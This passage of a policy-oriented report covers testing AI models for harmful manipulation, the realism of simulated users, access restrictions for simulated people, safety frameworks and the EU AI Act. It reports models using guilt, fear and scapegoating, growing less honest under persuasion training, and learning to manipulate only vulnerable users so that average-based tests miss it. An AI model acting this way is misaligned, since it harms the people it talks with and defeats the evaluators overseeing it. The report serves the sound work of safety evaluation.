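*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, measures both propensity and efficacy with real participants. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of learning:

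- reading six information cards that favoured one side, without any AI
- talking with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side but also had instructions not to deceive them or invent facts
- talking with the model when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges, after which participants could act on their opinions. In the policy studies, they discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate some of their bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safer fund and a riskier one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus of about $1 on their choice. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements, one of which was stronger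 but had a higher risk of side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- vilifying or scapegoating another group
- casting doubt on other people or institutions, such as the news media
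- casting doubt on the person's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Software checked the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the model's responses when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not. An operator can therefore get some manipulation just by giving the model a side to argue for. Fear, vilifying and guilt were the most common cues.

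The percentages for both conditions are approximate. The software scored about 95% of clear examples correctly, but only 57% of a set of difficult ones. People also disagree about what counts as an excessive appeal to fear. The large gap between the two conditions is more trustworthy than either condition's percentage, because the same software scored both.

### What the trials found

The study reports efficacy as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Suppose 40 of 100 people sign a petition after talking with an AI, and 25 of 100 sign after reading cards. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67, in the first group and 25/75, or 0.33, in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.0. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Although the odds are twice as high in the first group, people in that group were only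 1.6 times as likely to sign (40% versus 25%).

The table compares each AI condition with the cards. "Changed sides" covers people who first leaned away from the model's goal but ended up leaning towards it. "Strengthened" covers people who started out neutral or leaning towards the goal and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

| Outcome | Policy, goal only | Policy, goal and tactics | Finance, goal only | Finance, goal and tactics | Health, goal only | Health, goal and tactics |
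|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 1.83 | 2.10 | 3.05 | 3.44 | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Strengthened | 1.39 | 1.46 | 3.53 | 4.76 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Gave or staked money | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

The AI changed opinions more than it changed what people did with money. In the policy studies, about 46% of people with opposing views changed sides after talking with the model that had only a goal, compared with 31% after reading the cards. But 15% of that AI group donated, compared with 12% of card readers, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest effect on money was in finance, where 62% staked some of their bonus after talking with the model that used tactics, compared with 52% of card readers.

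In the health studies, the AI had little advantage over the cards, and the model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants in these studies found the model more repetitive and less helpful than participants in the other studies did.

The odds ratios exaggerate how much stronger the AI was in finance than elsewhere, because they compare the AI with the cards, and the finance cards had little effect. They strengthened the views of only 17% of eligible participants, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 58% for the health cards. After conversations that used the tactics, the figures were 49% for finance, 56% for policy and 59% for health. So finance had by far the highest odds ratio for strengthening but the lowest share of people whose views grew stronger. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which may have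 made them unusually convincing.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. Indian participants strengthened their views less in policy and health but were more willing to sign, seek advice or give up money. The researchers combined the conditions for these comparisons, so the differences may partly reflect how readily people in each country commit to things in a study, whether or not they have talked with an AI.

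### Do manipulative tactics make a model more persuasive?

Asking the model for manipulative cues more than tripled their frequency in the policy conversations but did not significantly change any of the four policy outcomes. In finance, the model asked to use these cues strengthened more people's views than the model given only a goal, and in health it got more people to change sides. The frequency of manipulative cues (propensity) therefore did not reliably predict their effect on people (efficacy).

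People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, so they do not show that these cues caused the difference. A model might, for example, start appealing to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends heavily on how much information a model supplies helps explain the weak link. A model can persuade people by presenting only the facts that favour its side, without any of the eight cues. If a developer trained a model to avoid the cues, it might stop frightening people but remain almost as persuasive. Measuring only efficacy would create the opposite problem, because it would also count people whom the model convinced with good arguments. The researchers call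 their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

### Small stakes and short chats

The largest bonus was about $3, which is very little compared with someone's savings. The researchers could not ethically raise the stakes enough to risk real harm to participants. Such an experiment can therefore show that a model influences small choices, but not how many people it could ruin financially.

The study may overestimate or underestimate the danger. Participants had no experience of the fictitious products and could not leave the page to look them up, which probably made them easier to influence. But the model had only one short conversation, while a romance scammer has weeks. The model without tactics also had instructions not to lie, which a fraudster would leave out.

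The study covered only text and did not include companionship, romance or messages based on detailed personal data. It also tested the model only as the manipulator in a conversation. Someone who uses a model to write posts for a fake campaign, or to choose the most harmful ones, would be using abilities that the study did not measure.

Google DeepMind first published results from this work in 2025 in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. A model card, also called a system card, is a developer's description of a new model and the tests run on it. The results also appeared in a report under the company's framework for handling dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* added how often the model used the cues and detailed results for each subject and country. These details affect how a reader would judge the model, because a single overall figure would hide the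 contrast between finance and health.

Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed manipulation or related subjects in public documents about their models. These tests have no settled standard, so one company's reassuring result may not be comparable with another's. For example, a company that used more persuasive cards as its control would report a lower odds ratio for the same model.

### How realistic are simulated users?

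Recruiting 10,000 people for every new model would be slow and expensive, so developers have good reason to use simulated users instead. Google DeepMind's researchers also tried this, using a model to play participants with different levels of knowledge and resistance. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses when the tested model was instructed to use them and in 22.3% when it was not. The simulation correctly showed that cues were more common with those instructions, but both rates were more than twice as high as in conversations with people. The researchers think this gap probably comes from differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

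Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured such differences in customer service. They replaced the simulated customers in an existing test with 451 real people, who carried out the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. They then compared 31 simulators with these people on behaviour, task success and ratings of the service. For each type of behaviour, they calculated

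score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

M is how often the simulator shows the behaviour, H is how often people show it, and min means the smaller of the two. The score is 100 when M and H are equal. If people express frustration in 20% of their messages and the simulator does in 5%, the score is 100 × 10/25, or 40.

The best simulator had an overall score of 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers tried something else instead of complaining. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. If simulated users are similarly cooperative with a manipulator, a test could make the manipulator look more effective than it is.

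But testing a model only on a simulation can also make it look less dangerous than it is. When o3 could not see its listener's views, it almost never persuaded the rational bot used by Moore and colleagues, but it persuaded about half of the people playing the same role. People may respond to rhetoric, misjudge the facts or volunteer useful information, which the bot could not do.

Simulated users are also less accurate for some groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that they represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. Since Google DeepMind found different responses in India, a test that relied on simulated users could be least accurate where developers most need a separate result.

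Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied a decision closer to manipulation. In an earlier experiment, people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu gave language models the same kind of choice. The table shows how often people and two of the models relied on answers to college mathematics questions.

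| Wording of the AI's answer | People | Phi 3.5 mini | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Moderately confident | 58.5% | 94.8% | 9.2% |
| Unsure | 14.6% | 83.3% | 0.0% |

A tester using Phi would conclude that people trust almost anything an AI tells them, while one using Qwen would conclude that they trust almost nothing. Wang and Hu tested larger models with a different method, and even the most accurate was wrong by an average of 22.5 percentage points. All the models were open and fairly old, so current ones may do better, but the example shows why testers need to check simulated users against real people before relying on them.

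### A better test is also a better practice target

Developers could respond by making simulated users more realistic. This would improve the tests, but it would also add to the risk they are testing for, because a manipulator can practise on a simulation that reacts like a real person. A fraudster could try thousands of approaches on it without alerting any victims.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) show that such practice can work on people. They trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers with different biographies chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict why customers chose each pitch.

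The simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches over the untrained model's about 56% of the time. Real people shown pairs of pitches preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, also 56%. The improvement is small, but the simulated audience was just an inexpensive model, GPT-4o mini, playing 20 characters. Practice with even a fairly crude simulation can evidently improve a model's pitches to real people.

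The training also made the models less honest, even though they were instructed to be truthful. Across the three tasks, harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten comparisons. The share of one model's social-media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the sales task that El and Zou tested on people, the share of misleading pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so dishonesty can hardly explain why people preferred the trained models' pitches.

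*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a persuader trained on one simulated person was also effective with simulated people based on models not used in its training. This suggests that the persuader had learned more than the quirks of a single model, but it does not show that the persuader would work on humans.

A manipulator can also use a less accurate simulation than a safety tester needs, because choosing between two messages only requires ranking them correctly. In the study by Wang and Hu, the estimates from Qwen 72B, one of the larger models, of how often people rely on an answer were off by an average of 30.9 points, but the model ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Much of that agreement comes from people trusting confident answers more, so a swindler would learn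 little from it. Still, the result shows that a simulation too inaccurate for safety testing can be useful for choosing wording.

Training on simulated users can produce manipulation that is hard to detect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to get good feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A test of such a model on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including nobody vulnerable. Even a much larger test could miss the problem if it reported only an average. Testers therefore need to include vulnerable users deliberately and report the results for them separately.

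### Testing simulations of populations

Most of these tests examine a model that talks with someone. A simulation that predicts how a population will behave needs a different test, because it may never have any contact with the people it could harm. The danger comes from the choices it helps an operator make, so a test could measure how much it improves them:

uplift = success with the simulation − success with the best alternative

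Suppose a propagandist has ten false stories to choose from. A story picked at random would convince 5% of readers, one picked by experienced human forecasters 7%, and one picked by the simulation 8%. The simulation's uplift is 1 percentage point, because the propagandist could have asked the forecasters instead. A test should also record the time and money the simulation saves.

Researchers have tested parts of the potential for misuse. Ashokkumar and colleagues' work on vaccination posts and El and Zou's trial of sales pitches both concern the choice of message. A fuller test would also measure how well a simulation identifies the people most likely to respond to a message, and whether it answers harmful requests that look like market research.

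The most serious uses are the hardest to test. Nobody could ethically stage a series of police raids to find out whether a simulation predicts where immigrants will hide. Testers could instead check the simulation's predictions against records that were not in the model's training data, such as records of how many families moved house or stopped using public services after an earlier change in the law. They could also test harmless substitutes, but the results might not hold for the harmful use.

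Publishing the results is also risky, since a propagandist could use a ranking of simulations by uplift to choose which one to use. The AnthroBench researchers faced a milder form of this problem, because someone could use their test to make a chatbot seem more human in order to manipulate people. They published it anyway because they judged that having no systematic way to measure such behaviour was the greater risk.

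## Should developers stage or restrict access?

A developer who finds that a simulation could help fraudsters or a police state has options ranging from attaching a label to refusing to build such systems at all. Each option gives up some of the benefit in the hope of preventing more of the harm.

### When holding a system back can work

In a staged release, a developer makes a system available step by step and takes each wider step only if the last one went well. Whether this prevents harm depends on three conditions:

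- People without access have no close substitute. If a swindler can download something nearly as good, restricting access mostly inconveniences honest users.
- The developer can observe misuse. Otherwise, a trouble-free first step is no evidence that the next one is safe.
- The developer can reverse the release. A company can close an account on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

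Developers can observe misuse more easily when a simulation converses than when it predicts how people will respond. A romance scam leaves weeks of messages, which staff can search if the model runs on the company's computers. A request to predict responses to two leaflets can look like market research, and any harm happens later and elsewhere. People denied access to one system can find many others that sound human, but few people have the material to copy a particular person who has published little.

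### Labels, logs and licences

Joon Sung Park's team, which built a simulated town in 2023, recommended that such characters always disclose that they are software, and that developers stop them from behaving inappropriately, such as returning a user's declaration of love. The team also wanted companies that host the characters to log users' inputs and the characters' replies. The researchers accepted that a log cannot prevent misuse by itself, but they thought the risk of exposure would discourage some people. They hoped the effort of building such a system, which had taken them about a year, would discourage others.

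The year of work it took to build the simulated town is no longer much of an obstacle. Park's team spent part of that year inventing the design, which it has published. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, have shortened the rest of the work. Park's team used them to revise and extend the analysis code for its 2026 study of digital twins. Someone who gave an agent the published design today would probably have a working copy of the town within days. Running the town was also expensive in 2023, when two simulated days with 25 characters cost thousands of dollars, but a fraudster needs only one character at a time.

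Logs are still useful where a company runs the model, but an operator who runs an open model privately has no reason to keep them.

Labels have a similar weakness, because fraudsters will leave them off. Even an accurate label may not make a message less persuasive, as Gallegos, Shani and colleagues report in *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a brief on AI-written policy messages. Labels are more useful for preventing honest mistakes, such as reading a simulated poll as a real one.

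Zhou and colleagues combined several mild measures when they released OdysSim, their model trained on records of human behaviour. They chose a research-oriented licence, listed intended and discouraged uses, and removed conversations containing personal information from the training data. They also asked users to label the model's output as synthetic and not to treat it as evidence about real people. They still released the data, tests, training method and finished model.

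A university or an established company would risk its reputation by breaking such a licence, but a fraudster already committing crimes has little to fear from breaching a contract. The release also meets none of the three conditions for staging. It supplies a substitute for what more cautious developers withhold, nobody can see how people use their copies, and the team cannot take the copies back. The added danger may still be modest, since several general models scored about as well on average in the team's own tests. The release also lets other researchers check the work and study how to detect such models.

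### Tiered access to copies of real people

The digital twins that Park's team made of 1,052 Americans raise a different problem, because each draws on a real person's two-hour account of their life. In a 2024 plan, Park, Zou and colleagues proposed two tiers of access after considering what users may ask, how much detail they get back, and who may ask.

| | Open tier | Restricted tier |
|---|---|---|
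| Questions | A fixed set of surveys and experiments, with suggestions for additions subject to review | Any question the researcher writes |
| Answers | Totals and averages for groups | Each twin's own answer |
| Who may ask | Academic researchers who sign a usage agreement | Researchers who also explain their purpose and the possible harm to participants, and win approval |

In both tiers, the interviews would stay at Stanford University, and researchers would send their questions to its server. The university would log use, participants could withdraw, and users would have to agree not to use the twins commercially. The researchers took these rules partly from genome banks, which also hold personal data that people have donated for research. Park makes the same comparison in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and argues that the person a twin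 portrays should own and control it.

The plan's worst case is that someone manipulates a twin into making defamatory statements and attributes them to the real person. Probing questions might also reveal who a participant is. Group averages reduce both risks but do not remove them. Suppose a researcher learns that 12 of 20 twins in a group admit to an embarrassing behaviour. If the researcher then asks about the same group without its only dentist and learns that 11 of 19 admit to it, the dentist's twin must have been one of the 12. The university would therefore need to set a minimum group size and check the log for overlapping requests.

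The 2026 revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, makes its code and overall results available for anyone to download. Academic researchers can apply for the answers that people and their AI twins gave to the fixed questions, with names removed. The team has not released the interviews or the twins themselves, and it rules out any commercial use of them.

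This arrangement meets all three conditions when it comes to protecting the participants. Nobody else has those interviews, the university can see who asks for what, and it can refuse further requests. It offers much less protection to everyone else, because the published code lets people build twins from interviews they conduct themselves. Park's team paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, or about $63,000 for all 1,052, which a political consultancy could afford.

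Investors have already put far more money into the same idea. Simile, which Park co-founded, raised $100 million in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding*, 2026). Bain Capital Ventures, one of its backers, reports a later round of more than $200 million in *The Human Layer of AI*. Simile cannot use the Stanford interviews because the participants consented only to academic research. It therefore needs other people's data and its own access rules. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) calls on policymakers and researchers to work together on monitoring and consent. This would protect most of the people being copied only if companies that sell twins took part.

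### Staged and withheld releases

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known example of a language model released in stages. In February 2019, the company announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

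The delay gave outside researchers nine months to study the risk. A group at Cornell University found that readers rated news stories from the full model only slightly more credible than stories from the version half its size, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little harm. But two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI was by then withholding something that people could get elsewhere. Once people had downloaded a version, OpenAI could learn of abuse only if someone noticed and reported it, which a competent propagandist would try to prevent. GPT-2 is also much weaker than today's models, so we can infer little from its uneventful release about the risks of releasing stronger ones.

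OpenAI kept more control over Voice Engine, which copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. When it described the system in March 2024, it had given access to only a small group of partners. They had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and OpenAI marked the audio to make it traceable. Because the model ran on its own servers, OpenAI could monitor how partners used it and cut them off. A year later, OpenAI had still not made the system generally available.

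Two months before that announcement, however, a political consultant had used another company's voice-cloning service to imitate President Biden in phone calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. OpenAI's caution could not prevent such calls while other companies sold similar tools. OpenAI's advice that banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity may have been more useful, because if banks follow it, it helps against fraud committed with any company's system.

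Microsoft has withheld one speech model and released another. In June 2024, its researchers described VALL-E 2, which imitates a voice from a few seconds of speech and matched human recordings on two standard tests. They called it purely a research project and said they had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. In August 2025, Microsoft published a different speech model, VibeVoice, for anyone to download. Within weeks it removed the code, explaining that people had used the model in ways the company had not intended. By then others had made copies, which stayed in circulation, so Microsoft could not reverse the release.

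### Thresholds for manipulation

A company can also decide in advance what it will do if tests show that a model has become dangerous. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangers its Frontier Safety Framework covers. A model reaches the framework's "critical capability level" for this danger if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be expected to result. The company says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches such a level. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

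Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold for manipulation, although the model changed many people's opinions in the company's own trials. These results are compatible because changing opinions in a short experiment is far from causing severe harm. But the stakes in the trials were small, so the company has to judge for itself how much the effects would grow outside the trials.

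OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would have reached the highest level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To qualify for tracking, a danger must now meet five criteria:

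- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- A realistic scenario would actually cause harm on that scale.
- The harm is new, in that people could not have caused it on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could undo it.

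OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria. It says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will instead deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI designed its criteria for catastrophes, so they exclude most of the harms that simulated people are likely to cause. It would take 4,000 frauds as large as the one at Arup to do $100 billion of damage. Changes of opinion also tend to fade, as they did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so they are not clearly irreversible. Persuasion more plausibly meets the novelty criterion, because a language model can keep up thousands of friendly conversations for much less than it would cost to employ people. Harms that fall outside the criteria can still be very serious, such as those that ruin many people one at a time.

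Critics objected to the change. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Another critic called the downgrading a mistake, given how persuasive language models are becoming. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 about the company's reasoning and got the answer that it was coherent but unconvincing, along with a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a subject for research.

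A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Fortune anonymously that he considered the decision reasonable. He thought that terms of service could cover malicious persuasion, and that the risk is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon. Testing is indeed difficult, but that could equally be a reason for more research. OpenAI created a separate list for dangers that need such research, and persuasion is not on that list either. The only remaining mention is in an entry about models that carry out long attacks by themselves, which refers to tricking people when the attack requires it.

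The omission affects what happens after an alarming test result. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. At the critical level, the 2025 framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. An equally alarming result on manipulation would not trigger such a halt. OpenAI could still act, but it would be relying on rules against misuse, which it can usually enforce only after someone has broken them.

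Fortune reported a related complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways to make an assistant imitate a person convincingly, so a test of the original model may miss the danger.

The advantage of thresholds over other forms of restriction is that the company decides before release, so it does not have to observe misuse or recall anything. But a threshold binds only the company that sets it, and people may still be able to get a similar system elsewhere. This puts pressure on companies to loosen their thresholds. OpenAI has said that it may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

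### Preconditions for using a simulation in policy

Luo and colleagues would restrict when officials may rely on the technology, but not the technology itself. They propose that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, and that simulating any population should require accountability and that population's participation.

Besides inaccuracy, Luo and colleagues worry that simulations of marginalised groups can perpetuate past discrimination. Records of how a group behaved under a discriminatory policy partly reflect that policy. Arrest records, for instance, depend on where the police looked as well as where people broke the law. A model that fits such records well can make past discrimination look like a scientific finding, which later modellers may use as their starting point. Luo and colleagues would therefore keep these simulations from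 playing a significant part in decisions unless modellers had calibrated them with the people concerned, compared the results with those people's own accounts, and stated what the model cannot capture. If that is impossible, the modellers should leave the group out and say so prominently.

Participation has to begin before anyone builds the model. Members of the population should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and later receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them. This can catch errors that experts miss. For example, the first version of the graduation model left out families, which any parent at the planning meeting could have pointed out. Luo and colleagues go further and count any conflict between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. That seems too strong, since community members can disagree with one another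 or be mistaken about how most people will act.

Accountability means being able to find out who made each choice. The official record would show who commissioned the simulation, who selected the scenarios and who checked the results. The body that commissioned the simulation would not control the checking. Luo and colleagues explain that American discrimination law generally requires a decision traceable to someone. If the important choices are hidden inside a model, the people it harms may have nothing to challenge in court.

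To support this, they ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". A report would explain who built the simulation and whom they consulted, how they tested it and why those tests were sufficient, and who should interpret the output. It would also describe how people have used the simulation, including the failures. Developers would update the report with each new use.

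Luo and colleagues expect even voluntary rules to have some effect, because few people build or use these simulations and governments will probably adopt them slowly. Elected officials also dislike taking the blame for a faulty model. As a warning, the paper cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which public support for nuclear power took more than 40 years to recover.

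These incentives apply to officials who need the public's trust. A government looking for the harshest deportation strategy has no reason to invite immigrants to help design the model, and would willingly forgo the report. The preconditions are therefore better suited to preventing honest mistakes than deliberate misuse.

Participation could even increase the risk of misuse. Immigrants without legal status tend to avoid interviews, but a housing agency that won their trust could build a much more accurate model with their help. A later government could then take over both the model and the interviews. Participants would need the right to withdraw, as they have at Stanford, and the agency would have to delete the data before a hostile government could seize it.

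### Refusing to build simulated people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that nobody should make "counterfeit people". In a passage that the neuroscientist Anil Seth reprints in Nautilus, Dennett reasons that democracy depends on citizens' informed consent, and that whoever controls people's attention can control their consent. He warns that fake people would hold that attention by playing on fears and anxieties, and would talk citizens into views that leave them open to more manipulation, or that citizens would stop paying attention and become passive.

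Dennett wanted the law to treat fake people like forged money, with severe penalties for making them and for passing them on. He also wanted technical markings like the patterns on banknotes that stop photocopiers from reproducing them. Like forged money, fake people can harm even those who never meet them, by making everyone more suspicious of the real thing. But the comparison fails for the markings, because a central bank issues all the genuine notes and can mark them, while genuine people carry no mark. Developers would have to mark the fakes instead, and a forger would simply not do so.

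Seth's own argument, written in October 2026 in response to the video model Griffin, is that acceptable uses lead to unacceptable ones. He recalls a company's pitch at a conference nearly a decade earlier. Holocaust survivors were dying, and German schools wanted pupils to keep hearing from them. The company first proposed recording long interviews and playing the relevant clip when a pupil asked a question, which Seth considers a creative solution. For questions that no clip could answer, it proposed using AI to generate a reply in the survivor's likeness. The speaker then suggested doing the same with dead parents and even dead children.

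The distinction between clips and generated replies is useful because a clip shows something the survivor really said. Nobody can check whether the survivor would have given a generated answer, especially to a question about events after their death. Seth also fears that a copy of a dead daughter would keep her parents from grieving and getting on with their lives. He presents this effect as likely but cites no study of it.

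Seth would ban only fakes that can pass for real people, so his proposal would allow an openly artificial tutor or a simulation of a crowd.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in an August 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people and not build it to be a person. He worries that users who know they are talking to software may still come to believe that it is conscious, and then campaign for its rights. A label would therefore address hardly any of his concern, though it would address much of Seth's. Suleyman would keep assistants useful while removing signs of an inner life, such as claims to have feelings or to suffer.

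Suleyman also expects that developers will soon be able to build such a system from existing models, ordinary code and well-written prompts. If he is right, one company's restraint could protect its own users but would not stop others from building these systems. Restraint by one large company would not have prevented Griffin either, since it came from a small company while much larger ones were debating the risks. A developer that refuses to build such a system does not have to detect misuse or recall copies, but only a rule that binds nearly every capable developer could prevent substitutes.

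### Who loses when access is restricted

Restrictions can also limit a powerful tool to a few users. Governments and large companies can usually satisfy an access committee or pay for their own system, but a tenants' association or a local newspaper cannot. In the deportation example, the likely abuser is a government, and restrictions tend to leave governments with access. Keeping the model secret would also worsen a problem that Luo and colleagues describe, in which officials and residents who cannot examine a model have to defer to those who can.

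But a developer could let independent experts question the model on a supervised server, on behalf of the people it simulates, and publish what they find. This would be a middle course between secrecy and giving everyone a copy. It would still carry a risk, since detailed findings about how a group responds to raids could help someone plan the next one.

Restricting access also hinders research. Park and colleagues considered admitting only researchers with approval from an ethics board, but noted that machine-learning researchers do not normally need such approval, so the rule could slow the field's use of the twins. Slower access delays studies of bias, privacy and misuse as well as harmless work. Researchers who cannot get an accurate system may test their defences on a poor one, then find that the defences fail against a better one.

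Restricting access to a voice-cloning tool can keep it from patients who would benefit. Doctors at a hospital in Rhode Island used OpenAI's Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a recording she had made for a school project. They had access because the hospital group was one of OpenAI's partners. Patients elsewhere had to wait or use another company's voice-cloning service.

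## What do laws require and forbid?

Most legal rules on simulated people concern one of four things: the harm an operator causes, whether users know they are talking with software, the kind of relationship offered to users, or the consent of the person being copied. Each rule applies to only some operators. For example, a duty to tell users that they are talking with AI does not apply to a simulation that nobody talks with.

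### Bans based on purpose or effect

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text.

Article 5 bans some practices outright. A system breaks its ban on manipulation only if it meets all of these conditions:

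- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition narrows the ban a great deal. A pharmacy chatbot that frightens a tired patient into refilling a useful prescription is manipulating her, but it probably does her no significant harm. The Act's definitions do not explain "significant". The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might be able to add up small losses across many users.

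A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It does not require deception, but it too applies only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness is not listed, so a regulator who wanted to protect a lonely widower would have to argue that bereavement is a "social situation".

The EU AI Act bans employers, schools and universities from using AI to infer the emotions of staff or students, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban in the same way. A school could therefore probably use software that guesses a pupil's mood from typed answers, but not a video tutor that infers it from the pupil's expression.

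Two other bans concern predictions about people. One forbids scoring people or groups on their behaviour or predicted personality if the score leads to them being treated badly without justification or in an unrelated context. The other forbids predicting, based only on someone's profile or personality, whether they will commit a crime.

Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

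The Act also makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must show that they comply with the Act, either by following the code or in some other way. OpenAI signed the code, so it has committed to assessing manipulation even though it no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and ask its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

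These duties may miss models built specially to imitate people. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Qwen3-8B, the model from which Zhou and colleagues made OdysSim, has about 8 billion parameters and learned from about 36 trillion tokens. A common estimate allows six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴

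That is about a sixth of the threshold, and the extra training on human behaviour added very little. The Commission can designate a smaller model only if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

### Duties to disclose

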